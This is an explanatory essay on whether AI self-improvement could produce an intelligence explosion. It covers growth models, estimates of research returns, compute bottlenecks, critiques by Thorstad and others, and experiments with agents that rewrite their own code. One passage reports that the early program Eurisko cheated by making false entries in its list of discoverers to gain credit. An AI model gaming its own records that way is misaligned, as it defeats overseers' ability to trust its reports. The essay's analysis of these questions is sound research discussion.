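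For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the integral is infinite. Growth is still much faster than exponential, because capability squares in each equal period, for instance from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Ord thinks such a formula could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. Kurzweil favoured it in a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But the result is sensitive to the formula's exact form. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity, and any rise in the difficulty of research could reduce growth to exponential or slower.

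### Generation time

More importantly, Ord argues that improvement comes in steps. An AI must design a successor, which must then be trained and tested before it can contribute. He compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. People do not notice steps that short, but one round of AI development can take months or years.

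If *A*<sub>*n*</sub> is the capability after *n* rounds, then

*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>)

If the gain in each round is the square of the current capability, a capability of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The corresponding smooth equation, with *p* = 2, reaches infinity by the end of the first round, when the stepwise version has only doubled. If every round takes six months, stepwise capability rises more than three-million-fold in two and a half years, but it remains finite at every date because only finitely many rounds have taken place by then and each adds a finite amount.

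Infinity is possible only if the generation time, the length of a round, falls towards zero. Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions:

- The generation times, added up over endlessly many rounds, must come to a finite total.
- Capability must pass every finite level if the rounds continue for long enough.

He names the first the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on meet it because they total 2 years. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their total grows without limit, although the first million would take only about 14 years. The second condition is much easier to meet, since even gains that shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually add up to more than any number. Capability passes every level in a finite time if and only if both conditions hold.

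Ord illustrates this with two loops that both start with a capability of 1. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. This loop has no singularity, but in just over two years its capability grows to a number with more than 600 digits. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Its capability is about 3 after the same two years, though it has a singularity and becomes infinite after a century. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it grows in the years that matter to a forecaster.

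Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and developing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it, such as its tools and instructions, within seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default for an explosive loop.

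Growth faster than exponential requires rounds that keep getting shorter or that bring ever larger percentage gains. If rounds stop getting shorter and each adds the same percentage, growth is exponential, and Ord considers this quite plausible. Suppose each round makes an AI 50% more capable, and automation cuts the length of a round from twelve months to one. Capability would at first grow exponentially at 1.5-fold a year, then accelerate as the rounds shortened, then grow exponentially at about 130-fold a year, and finally level off as it neared a ceiling.

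This sequence could mislead anyone who extends the middle part. A quantity that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would never reach infinity if the pattern continued, though its growth looks like the start of a hyperbola. The doubling time can mislead too, because it falls both when rounds get shorter and when each round achieves more. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

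### The choice of measure

All these models represent capability as a number, but nobody knows which number to use. Researchers could agree on which of two AIs was more intelligent and still disagree about whether it was two or ten times as intelligent.

Princeton CITP drew a comparison with chess, where the best programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. If returns to machine design were similarly logarithmic, intelligence would be roughly proportional to *T* log *T* after a long time *T*, and would grow only fifteenfold between year 100 and year 1,000.

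But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ord observes that the straight line in Elo is therefore an exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If the speed at which an AI designs its successor depends on something like its Elo rating, self-improvement hardly accelerates. If that speed depends on something like the odds of winning, the chess record fits the equation with a power of *A*, and *p* could be above or below 1. CITP acknowledges that nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess.

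Replacing a quantity with its logarithm does not change whether there is a singularity, because if the quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm. It can change whether growth is faster than exponential, since the logarithm of a doubly exponential curve is an ordinary exponential.

Other measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time between an AI's mistakes on some set of tasks becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. Ord warns that the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI completes half the time, behaves somewhat like this. The measures in these models also differ from complexity, in the sense of how much information it takes to describe organised structure. Software that is improved to do the same job with half the computing power may be no more complex than before.

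### Why measuring *p* may not settle it

A measurement of the exponent *p* would decide between the possible futures, but it would have to be very precise. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, and researchers can establish only that *p* lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The second doubling would take 12.9 months at 0.9 and 11.2 months at 1.1, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data. After about fifteen years, capability would be infinite at 1.1 but only about 1,500 times its starting level at 0.9.

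The exponent might also change. Whether there is a singularity depends on *f*(*A*) at every level of capability, but researchers can measure *f*(*A*) only at the levels AI has already reached. Returns could improve or collapse beyond those levels. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the formula, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and recommends watching how the exponent changes and how far generation times can fall.

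*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes tests based on records of power use and data bandwidth as well as benchmark scores. A firm physical limit on power would be more informative than a growth rate, since it would also apply to capabilities that no AI has yet reached. However, the more an AI could learn to do with the same power, the less this limit would constrain its capability.

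### Diminishing returns

Walsh argues that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount, because the easy improvements come first. For example, gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also have an infinite total, as with 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

The reply is correct, but those gains add up extremely slowly. Their total passes 10 only after 12,367 rounds, and 20 only after more than 272 million. At one round a week, reaching 10 would take over two centuries. Yampolskiy's series therefore leads to an explosion only if the rounds also get much shorter, which is Ord's other condition. Yampolskiy also suggests that a better AI may find more valuable improvements. This would help his case more if true, but he offers it only as a possibility.

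Yampolskiy thinks Walsh's strongest objection is probably that being good at a task differs from being able to make oneself better at it, so even a very intelligent AI might be unable to raise its own intelligence much. He answers that an AI better than people in every field would also be better at AI research, and would improve its successor if improvement were possible, but this leaves open how much improvement is possible.

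The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and criticises a model by the technologist Ramez Naam in which self-improvement stalls. Naam measures intelligence by the ability to do AI research. If a mind at level 1 can build one at level 2, but the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its level, the level-2 mind can manage twice the difficulty its builder could, because it has twice the ability. It can therefore build a mind at level 2.83. The next minds reach levels 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and the series never passes 4.

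This ceiling comes from giving each machine the same limited effort and making it start from nothing. Suppose instead that each machine builds on its predecessors' work. Reaching level *A* still takes a total effort proportional to *A*<sup>2</sup>, but effort now accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*. Capability then grows linearly without limit, which is the case *p* = 0. Naam's assumption about difficulty still rules out an explosion, but it does not imply that progress stops. The essay, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, adds that an AI could obtain more computing power for each step.

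### Computational complexity

Naam thought that the difficulty might rise even faster than the square, perhaps exponentially. This idea draws on *computational complexity theory*, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem increases with its size. A well-known example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities, where each added city multiplies the number of possible routes. The argument is that if intelligence consists of solving such problems, an AI with a million times our computing power could solve only slightly larger ones, and would gain only slightly from doing so.

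*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of this argument. Complexity theory's discouraging results mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas people usually need a good answer in a typical case. For example, researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. An AI can also specialise, use faster hardware or change the problem, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor for robots to follow.

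Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large consequences. By their ratings in 2016, the chess program Komodo would score about 94% against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The same pattern appears in biology. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although the extra neurons may well have brought diminishing returns, humans have changed the planet far more than cats have.

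These points defeat the claim that computational hardness makes powerful AI impossible, but they do not show that *p* is above 1. An AI could outclass every human and still find each further improvement to itself harder than the last. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that limits on computation plausibly apply to brains as well as machines, so a robot would need only better imperfect shortcuts than ours to outperform us. This is a good argument about relative ability, but it does not determine the shape of the growth curve. For that, researchers would need to know how much more work each improvement in AI design takes, and general theorems about hard problems do not give that number.

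### Ceilings

Growth must end somewhere, and Ord lists several places where it might. They would affect the curve differently.

| Limit | Why it might hold | Likely effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Finite matter and energy within reach | A very high plateau, then slow growth if AI spreads through space |
| Hardware | Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A plateau until a new kind of hardware arrives, then another rise |
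| Algorithms | Even the best neural network may be far from the best possible design | Software gains stop, and progress falls back to the pace at which computing power grows |
| Training data | Some skills depend on information that nobody has recorded | Some abilities level off while others keep rising, or all wait for new data |

The physical limits are far off. Sandberg cites a bound of about 10<sup>43</sup> bits on the information a one-kilogram object a metre in size could hold. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, so exponential growth in its use of matter and energy would eventually have to end. The limits on algorithms and data could take effect much sooner. Ord adds that the first self-improving AI might have flaws that stop the process earlier, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

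A limit on the speed of self-improvement slows growth but does not stop it. If an AI can add only a fixed amount of capability each year, for example because new data arrive at a steady rate, its capability grows linearly. If it can add only a fixed percentage each year, for example because each generation takes some minimum time, its capability grows exponentially.

The height of a ceiling may have little effect on when AI reaches it. In the version of Solomonoff's model without a floor, computers become a thousand times faster only about a day and a half before they become a million times faster. With the half-year floor, they reach those levels at years 7 and 12. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will compress more than three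 years of progress at recent rates into less than one year. They put the probability of compressing more than ten years of progress into that time at about 20%.

### What a break requires

A trend can break even if *p* is below 1, although much of the debate is about whether *p* is above 1. Take the earlier case in which *λ* is 0.4, *β* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.8. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year, and AI then suddenly does the work of a thousand times as many researchers. Efficiency at first grows about 16 times as fast, because 1,000<sup>0.4</sup> is about 16. The growth rate then falls, because *p* is below 1, but it stays above its old level until efficiency has risen a millionfold. That takes just under seven years, compared with twenty on the old trend.

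This calculation assumes that a millionfold gain is possible and that the new researchers have enough computing power for their experiments. If either assumption is wrong, the acceleration could end much sooner. Even an exponent above 1 would not help much if the limit were just above the present level.

Ord likewise warns that AI progress could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. A trend's growth rate only needs to rise well above its old level and stay there for a while for the trend to break upwards. Whether it does depends on how much research AI adds, how quickly ideas get harder to find, how short a generation can become and how far away the ceiling is. The equations show how these quantities combine, but the quantities themselves have to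 be measured.

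## Measurements of how hard progress is

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on whether AI can add researchers faster than research gets harder. Economists have measured this difficulty for many human technologies. Several groups have also estimated the research returns *r* for AI software. In practice, *r* is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input.

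### Research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, then divide the growth rate by that number to get productivity. If twice as many researchers produce the same 2% growth, research productivity has halved.

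Their best-known example is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years. Thorstad adds that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of medical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

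These declines don't measure how much the researchers achieved, so they are incomplete evidence against a self-improving AI. The table compares how often output doubled with how often research effort had to double to keep that pace.

| | Output doubles every | Effort must double every | Output doublings per effort doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 2 years | 10 years | About 5 |
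| US income per person | 35 years | 13 years | About 0.4 |

Suppose AI researchers ran on these chips and their number grew in proportion to chip density. Each doubling of density would double the workforce, while the next doubling would need only about 14% more research effort, so progress would accelerate even as each researcher achieved less. The case is artificial, because somebody must build factories for the new chips and pay for them, but it shows that falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion. In the economy as a whole, however, each doubling of income takes about six and a half times as much research as the last, so a workforce that grew only in proportion to income would fall further behind with each doubling.

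### Design complexity

Progress may be hard partly because technologies are complex. In 2011 James McNerney and three colleagues modelled a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. An inventor picks a component at random and tries new versions of it and of every component that depends on it. The inventor keeps the new versions only if they cost less in total than the old ones.

If the components are independent, halving their costs makes the next improvement about half as likely, because fewer of the possible versions are even cheaper. If each change affects three components, all three usually have to turn out well together, so halving their costs makes an improvement about one-eighth as likely. In the simplest version of the model, to halve a technology's cost, inventors must double their total number of attempts when the components are independent, multiply it by eight when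 each change affects three components, and multiply it by about a thousand when each change affects ten. Where some components have more connections than others, the one that is hardest to improve eventually determines how fast the technology's cost falls.

In the terms used for AI software, these cases have research returns of 1, ⅓ and ⅒. A self-improving AI with a tangled design would therefore slow down. It would slow down more if each improvement added connections, because the added complexity would directly limit further growth in complexity.

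*The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?* is a LessWrong discussion of whether the result applies to intelligence. One participant quotes Hanson's view that minds, like cities, improve best by gradual steps, because nobody knows enough to redesign so many interdependent parts at once. Another answers that human inventors' brains stayed the same while their technologies became more complicated, but an AI's abilities would grow with the complexity of its design. A third asks how far engineers could avoid the slowdown by keeping the parts of a design separate.

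The last two points both show limits of the model. The model assumes an inventor who changes parts blindly, so it resembles natural selection more than engineering. A designer who can predict how parts will interact needs fewer attempts, and one who can reduce the connections between parts makes every later improvement easier. Chips have billions of interconnected parts, yet their density improved far faster than the simplest version of the model would allow. The model gives a good reason to expect difficulty to rise with complexity, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate for AI.

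### Research returns in AI software

Software is the part of AI that can improve fastest without new factories. Researchers usually measure its progress by how much less computing power a newer program needs to match an older one. They then compare this gain with the growth in research input.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this for several areas of AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for the research group Epoch AI, measuring research input by the number of papers published in a field. The table also includes a 2024 estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden's estimate for computer vision, and the newest estimate, from Tadepalli's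 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Estimate | Area | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
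| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below 1. The inputs are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models rely on "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of papers about language would miss that work.

Their second method uses data from OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT instead of papers. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting computing power at two-thirds, they estimate that research input grew roughly 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency roughly tripled. This gives an *r* of about 0.96, half their estimate from papers about language. The estimate leaves out university research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value could be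 higher.

The figure for efficiency is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building and using a model. They assume that both research input and efficiency triple every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. If they kept their figure for input, 1.5-fold growth in efficiency would give an *r* of 0.37, which implies a fizzle, and tenfold growth would give 2.1, which implies an explosion.

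Tadepalli objects that earlier estimates mostly used the wrong kind of efficiency. They were based on the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. The best available figure for running models comes from a few openly available models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from training and gets 1.07, counting only staff as research input. If the input grew as fast as Ho and Whitfill's combination of staff and computing power, the same method would give about 0.8.

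Tadepalli also criticises the usual model for assuming that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli divides research into tasks. AI must need less computing power for the tasks it can already do, and take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people slow the research. The supply of AI labour does not grow if AI only learns new tasks, because the same computing power has to cover more of them.

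Tadepalli measures how quickly AI takes over tasks by its time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every 131 days after 2023, and slightly under half of that growth came from better software. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work people still do. This puts the returns for the second condition at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so that condition looks easier to meet. But the calculation assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and that real research has the same mix of short and long tasks as the tests. A short task that needs unusual judgement could still require people long after AI has mastered much longer ones.

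Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This share is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing that the speed of efficiency gains matters most. An explosion occurs in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth by that measure, and in none in the slowest fifth.

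Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model must increase research effort to keep progress from slowing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If the next tripling takes three times as much research effort, a seven-point gain must triple that effort, which means raising it about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period in which the company's models improved by 16 points. Even if that report is accurate, productivity rose only about 9% per point.

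This suggests the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the authors think the gains per point are rising. If the fourfold gain had come entirely from the last eight points, it would have averaged about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. On the other hand, they think the engineers overestimated the gain, and faster engineering raises total research effort less than proportionally because research also needs computing power.

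### Computing power as a bottleneck

Nearly all these estimates of *r* assume that more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. How far they can do so depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, usually written *σ*. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, *σ* is 2. When *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1, they are complements. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions.

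Even when researchers and computing power are complements, the exact elasticity of substitution between them, *σ*, matters a great deal. If the two start with equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers can raise research effort by at most a factor of 2<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>.

| Elasticity *σ* | Largest possible gain from unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
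| 0.61 | 3 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a case in which research becomes at most 30 times faster, a limit that comes from estimates for other parts of the economy. That limit would rule out endless acceleration, but a 30-fold increase would still break every recent trend in AI. The break would be much smaller if the substitution between research tasks were 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

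In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure *σ* for AI research. They collected wages, staff numbers and computing costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 yearly observations. They then examined how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to labour.

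The first calculation gave an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of 2.58, which suggests that they are strong substitutes. The second gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make the two inputs perfect complements.

The calculations differ in what they count as an input. In a simplified example, a laboratory has 1,000 units of computing power for research, and the most advanced model takes 100 units to train, so the laboratory can run ten experiments at full scale. A few years later it has 10,000 units, but an advanced model now takes 1,000, so it can still run only ten. The laboratory's input has grown tenfold if measured in computing power, but has not grown if measured in full-scale experiments.

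The first calculation uses raw computing power, which became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose, as one would expect if it was replacing labour. The second uses experiments nearly as large as the most advanced models. These became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies still spent a larger share of their money on these experiments, which suggests they had no good substitute.

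Both ways of counting are reasonable, and the choice depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If an idea that works in a small model reliably works in a model a thousand times larger, raw computing power is the better measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that progress has been faster in large models than in small ones, so some improvements may appear only at full scale. An AI that was better than people at predicting large-scale results from small trials would need fewer large experiments, but we can't estimate how much better it would be from past spending by human researchers.

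The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. The second calculation therefore treats the number of full-scale experiments as constant, although this number is one of the inputs being studied. The first result depends heavily on how computing prices are calculated. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

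Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, in which *σ* is 1. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight in research, doubling only the number of researchers raises research effort by just 26%. This cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its value. Their figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates are also below 1. An explosion driven by software alone would then need an uncorrected *r* above 3, which only the upper ends of a few ranges reach.

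Newman's sceptical essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a similar argument without a formula. He imagines AI multiplying the research workforce by a hundred while the supply of chips grows much more slowly, so the new researchers have far more ideas than they can test. He thinks the pace of progress might double for some years, or hold steady as the problems get harder. He allows that AI well beyond human ability could learn more from each experiment and might then start a rapid loop of self-improvement. His hundredfold figure is a rough guess, but the argument depends only on the workforce growing much faster than the supply of chips.

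Newman also gives an example of feedback too weak to sustain itself. A factory that spends $10 million a year on production invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. The savings of $300,000 a year take more than 16 years to repay the investment, so they cannot finance an accelerating series of improvements.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad combines several of these difficulties into a broader case against the hypothesis that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This hypothesis is much stronger than the claim that AI will break past trends, so some of his arguments can succeed against it without ruling out a large acceleration.

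He first argues that sustained growth this fast would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence, and a few suggestive considerations are not enough. This is a sound reason to doubt anyone who is confident of an explosion. It is a weaker argument against a temporary acceleration, since farming and industry both raised growth rates enormously. It also doesn't support a forecast that the old trend will continue, because that forecast needs a reason too once AI starts doing the research.

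He bases his argument for diminishing returns on his comparison of research to a pond that nobody restocks. He grants that people are held back partly because they must learn ever more before they can contribute, a problem AI would largely avoid. But he thinks even a modest decline in productivity would become severe over many rounds of self-improvement.

The main reply is that total progress can speed up even as productivity per researcher falls, if the number of AI researchers grows faster than their productivity falls. Forethought gives this reply in general terms, and the record of chip research shows how it could work. Thorstad says that his claim is about how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI can supply. He therefore also needs the premise that the supply will grow too slowly to offset the fall in productivity. An *r* below 1 would establish this premise,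 but the estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show that it is below 1.

He has a better argument in bottlenecks, because a larger workforce does not remove them. Better hardware requires mines, factories and electricity however quickly software improves, and existing algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Estimates of *σ* are too uncertain to rule out this objection. But if research could run ten times faster before a bottleneck limited it, the old trend would not hold.

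Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are now about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely produces too much heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits mainly affect Moore's law in its narrow sense, the growth in the number of transistors per chip. Companies can still buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better software can also get more out of existing chips. Money and electricity will eventually limit the number of chips, but we can't predict when from the limits on transistor size.

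His last argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This result depends on how performance is measured, because a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another, as with the chess ratings. The estimates of *r* avoid this problem because they are based on the number of AI researchers, not their intelligence. But adding copies of an AI helps only if the copies are good enough to do the research. Ho and Whitfill observe that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have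 had little effect on the world.

Thorstad then uses the record of Moore's law to argue against Bostrom. Bostrom models an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He imagines that capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Recalcitrance would then fall as capacity rises, and an AI that added its own growing effort would improve hyperbolically. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

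The correction is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. The effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Density rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If an AI's research effort had grown in proportion to chip density, Bostrom's formula would still have given hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's stronger objection is that density is not intelligence. That objection leaves Bostrom without evidence for an intelligence explosion, but it does not show that the returns are too low for one.

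### What human research can show about AI

These measurements are mainly of human research. Using them to forecast AI research assumes that the same pattern will hold when AI does the work, and part of the argument for a break is that it won't. Sceptics make this assumption when they extrapolate the decline in human research productivity, and so do people who treat an *r* above 1 measured in human research as evidence for an explosion.

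The assumption is more reasonable for the rising difficulty of finding ideas than for the loss from having many researchers work at once. If ideas get harder to find because the easy ones have gone, AI will face much the same difficulty. But the loss from duplicated work may be quite different for AI. A thousand copies of one AI could share everything they learn, or they could all have the same idea and waste most of their effort. The estimates of *r* combine both effects, so they don't show how much of *r* would change with AI.

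Ho and Whitfill also warn against applying the equations to a sudden increase in researchers. The model was written for an economy in which research grows by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the workforce might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equations imply that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

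Newer data will include more work by AI, which a count of human staff misses. Research input will then appear to grow more slowly than it does, and *r* will appear too high. Newman's first suggested indicator compares the pace of improvement with the growth of research spending, which at least includes what companies pay to run their AI researchers. He would count progress that needs exponentially rising spending as evidence against an explosion. Yet human chip research also needed rising effort, and its returns were still high enough for a feedback loop.

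Experiments could separate some of these effects. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group achieves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of research labour, and using AI instead of people to make the experiment cheaper. Using AI would also mean measuring AI researchers, which are the kind the forecasts are about.

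## Experiments with AI that improves AI

People have been building small versions of the self-improvement loop since the 1970s. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, a program that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. It could revise its own methods because some of the rules described how to change the rules. By Lenat's account, the program produced nothing good for the first five years. It later produced some useful results, but it also learned to cheat. According to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, it gained credit by making false entries in its list of discoverers. Eventually it stalled. Lenat had to supply the knowledge for each new subject by hand, and he was frustrated enough by that work to start Cyc, a project to give computers a large store of general knowledge.

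Today's language models come with much of the knowledge that Eurisko lacked, and they can write programs, so researchers have returned to the idea.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Most of the recent experiments try to improve an *agent*, a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent leaves the language model unchanged and rewrites the code around it, which determines what tools the model has, what it remembers and how it checks its work. This is far cheaper than training a new model.

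*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system picks agents with high scores more often, but any agent can be picked, because a weak version may lead to a strong one.

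After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were sensible but unspectacular. For example, the agent learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole thing, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

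The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its descendants, made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, but it still reached 39% on SWE-bench. So repeated attempts by the same agent were enough for 19 of the 30 points, without self-improvement. The other 11 are evidence that better agents were also better at rewriting themselves. The archive mattered even more, since a version that always built on the latest agent reached only 23%.

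This method depends on the tests being similar to self-improvement. An agent that gets better at programming should get better at rewriting itself, but one that gets better at poetry may not. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed procedure to choose what the agent should try to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code that the agent could rewrite. In 100 rounds, the new system learned to predict with 71% accuracy whether conferences had accepted a research paper. When the original improver made all the changes, the typical run never scored above zero. However, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

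They then tested the improver separately from the agents it had improved, using a task it hadn't seen before: grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Starting from the same agent and given 50 rounds, the original improver typically failed to produce an agent that scored above zero, while the evolved improver typically produced one that scored 0.62. Of the experiments here, this one shows most clearly that a loop can improve the ability to improve. The evolved improver had developed by itself a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked, and it used both.

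The zero exaggerates the difference, because the original agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format. The advantage also faded when the researchers let the system go on rewriting its improver for 200 rounds. It reached 0.64 with the head start and 0.61 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The better improver got results sooner but hardly raised the final score. When the system started from a marking program that people had designed, it raised the score from 0.67 to 0.70, so 0.64 was probably not the highest possible score.

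*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. The system, AIDE², ran for eight days without human help and tried 99 rewrites of the agent's code. It graded each version on tasks such as training models and improving algorithms, always with the same budget so that no version could get a better grade by spending more. It kept seven of the rewrites. It found the first two within six attempts, and the other five took about 16 attempts each. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

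But those two years of human work also went into the result. In the main run, the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites and never changed, so the improving agent was not the one making the improvements. The researchers later had one of the improved agents do the rewriting. It also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job better than the engineers' agent, and more runs were too expensive. *What Improves, Who Drives It* makes the general point that a series of better research agents does not by itself show that the process producing them has improved.

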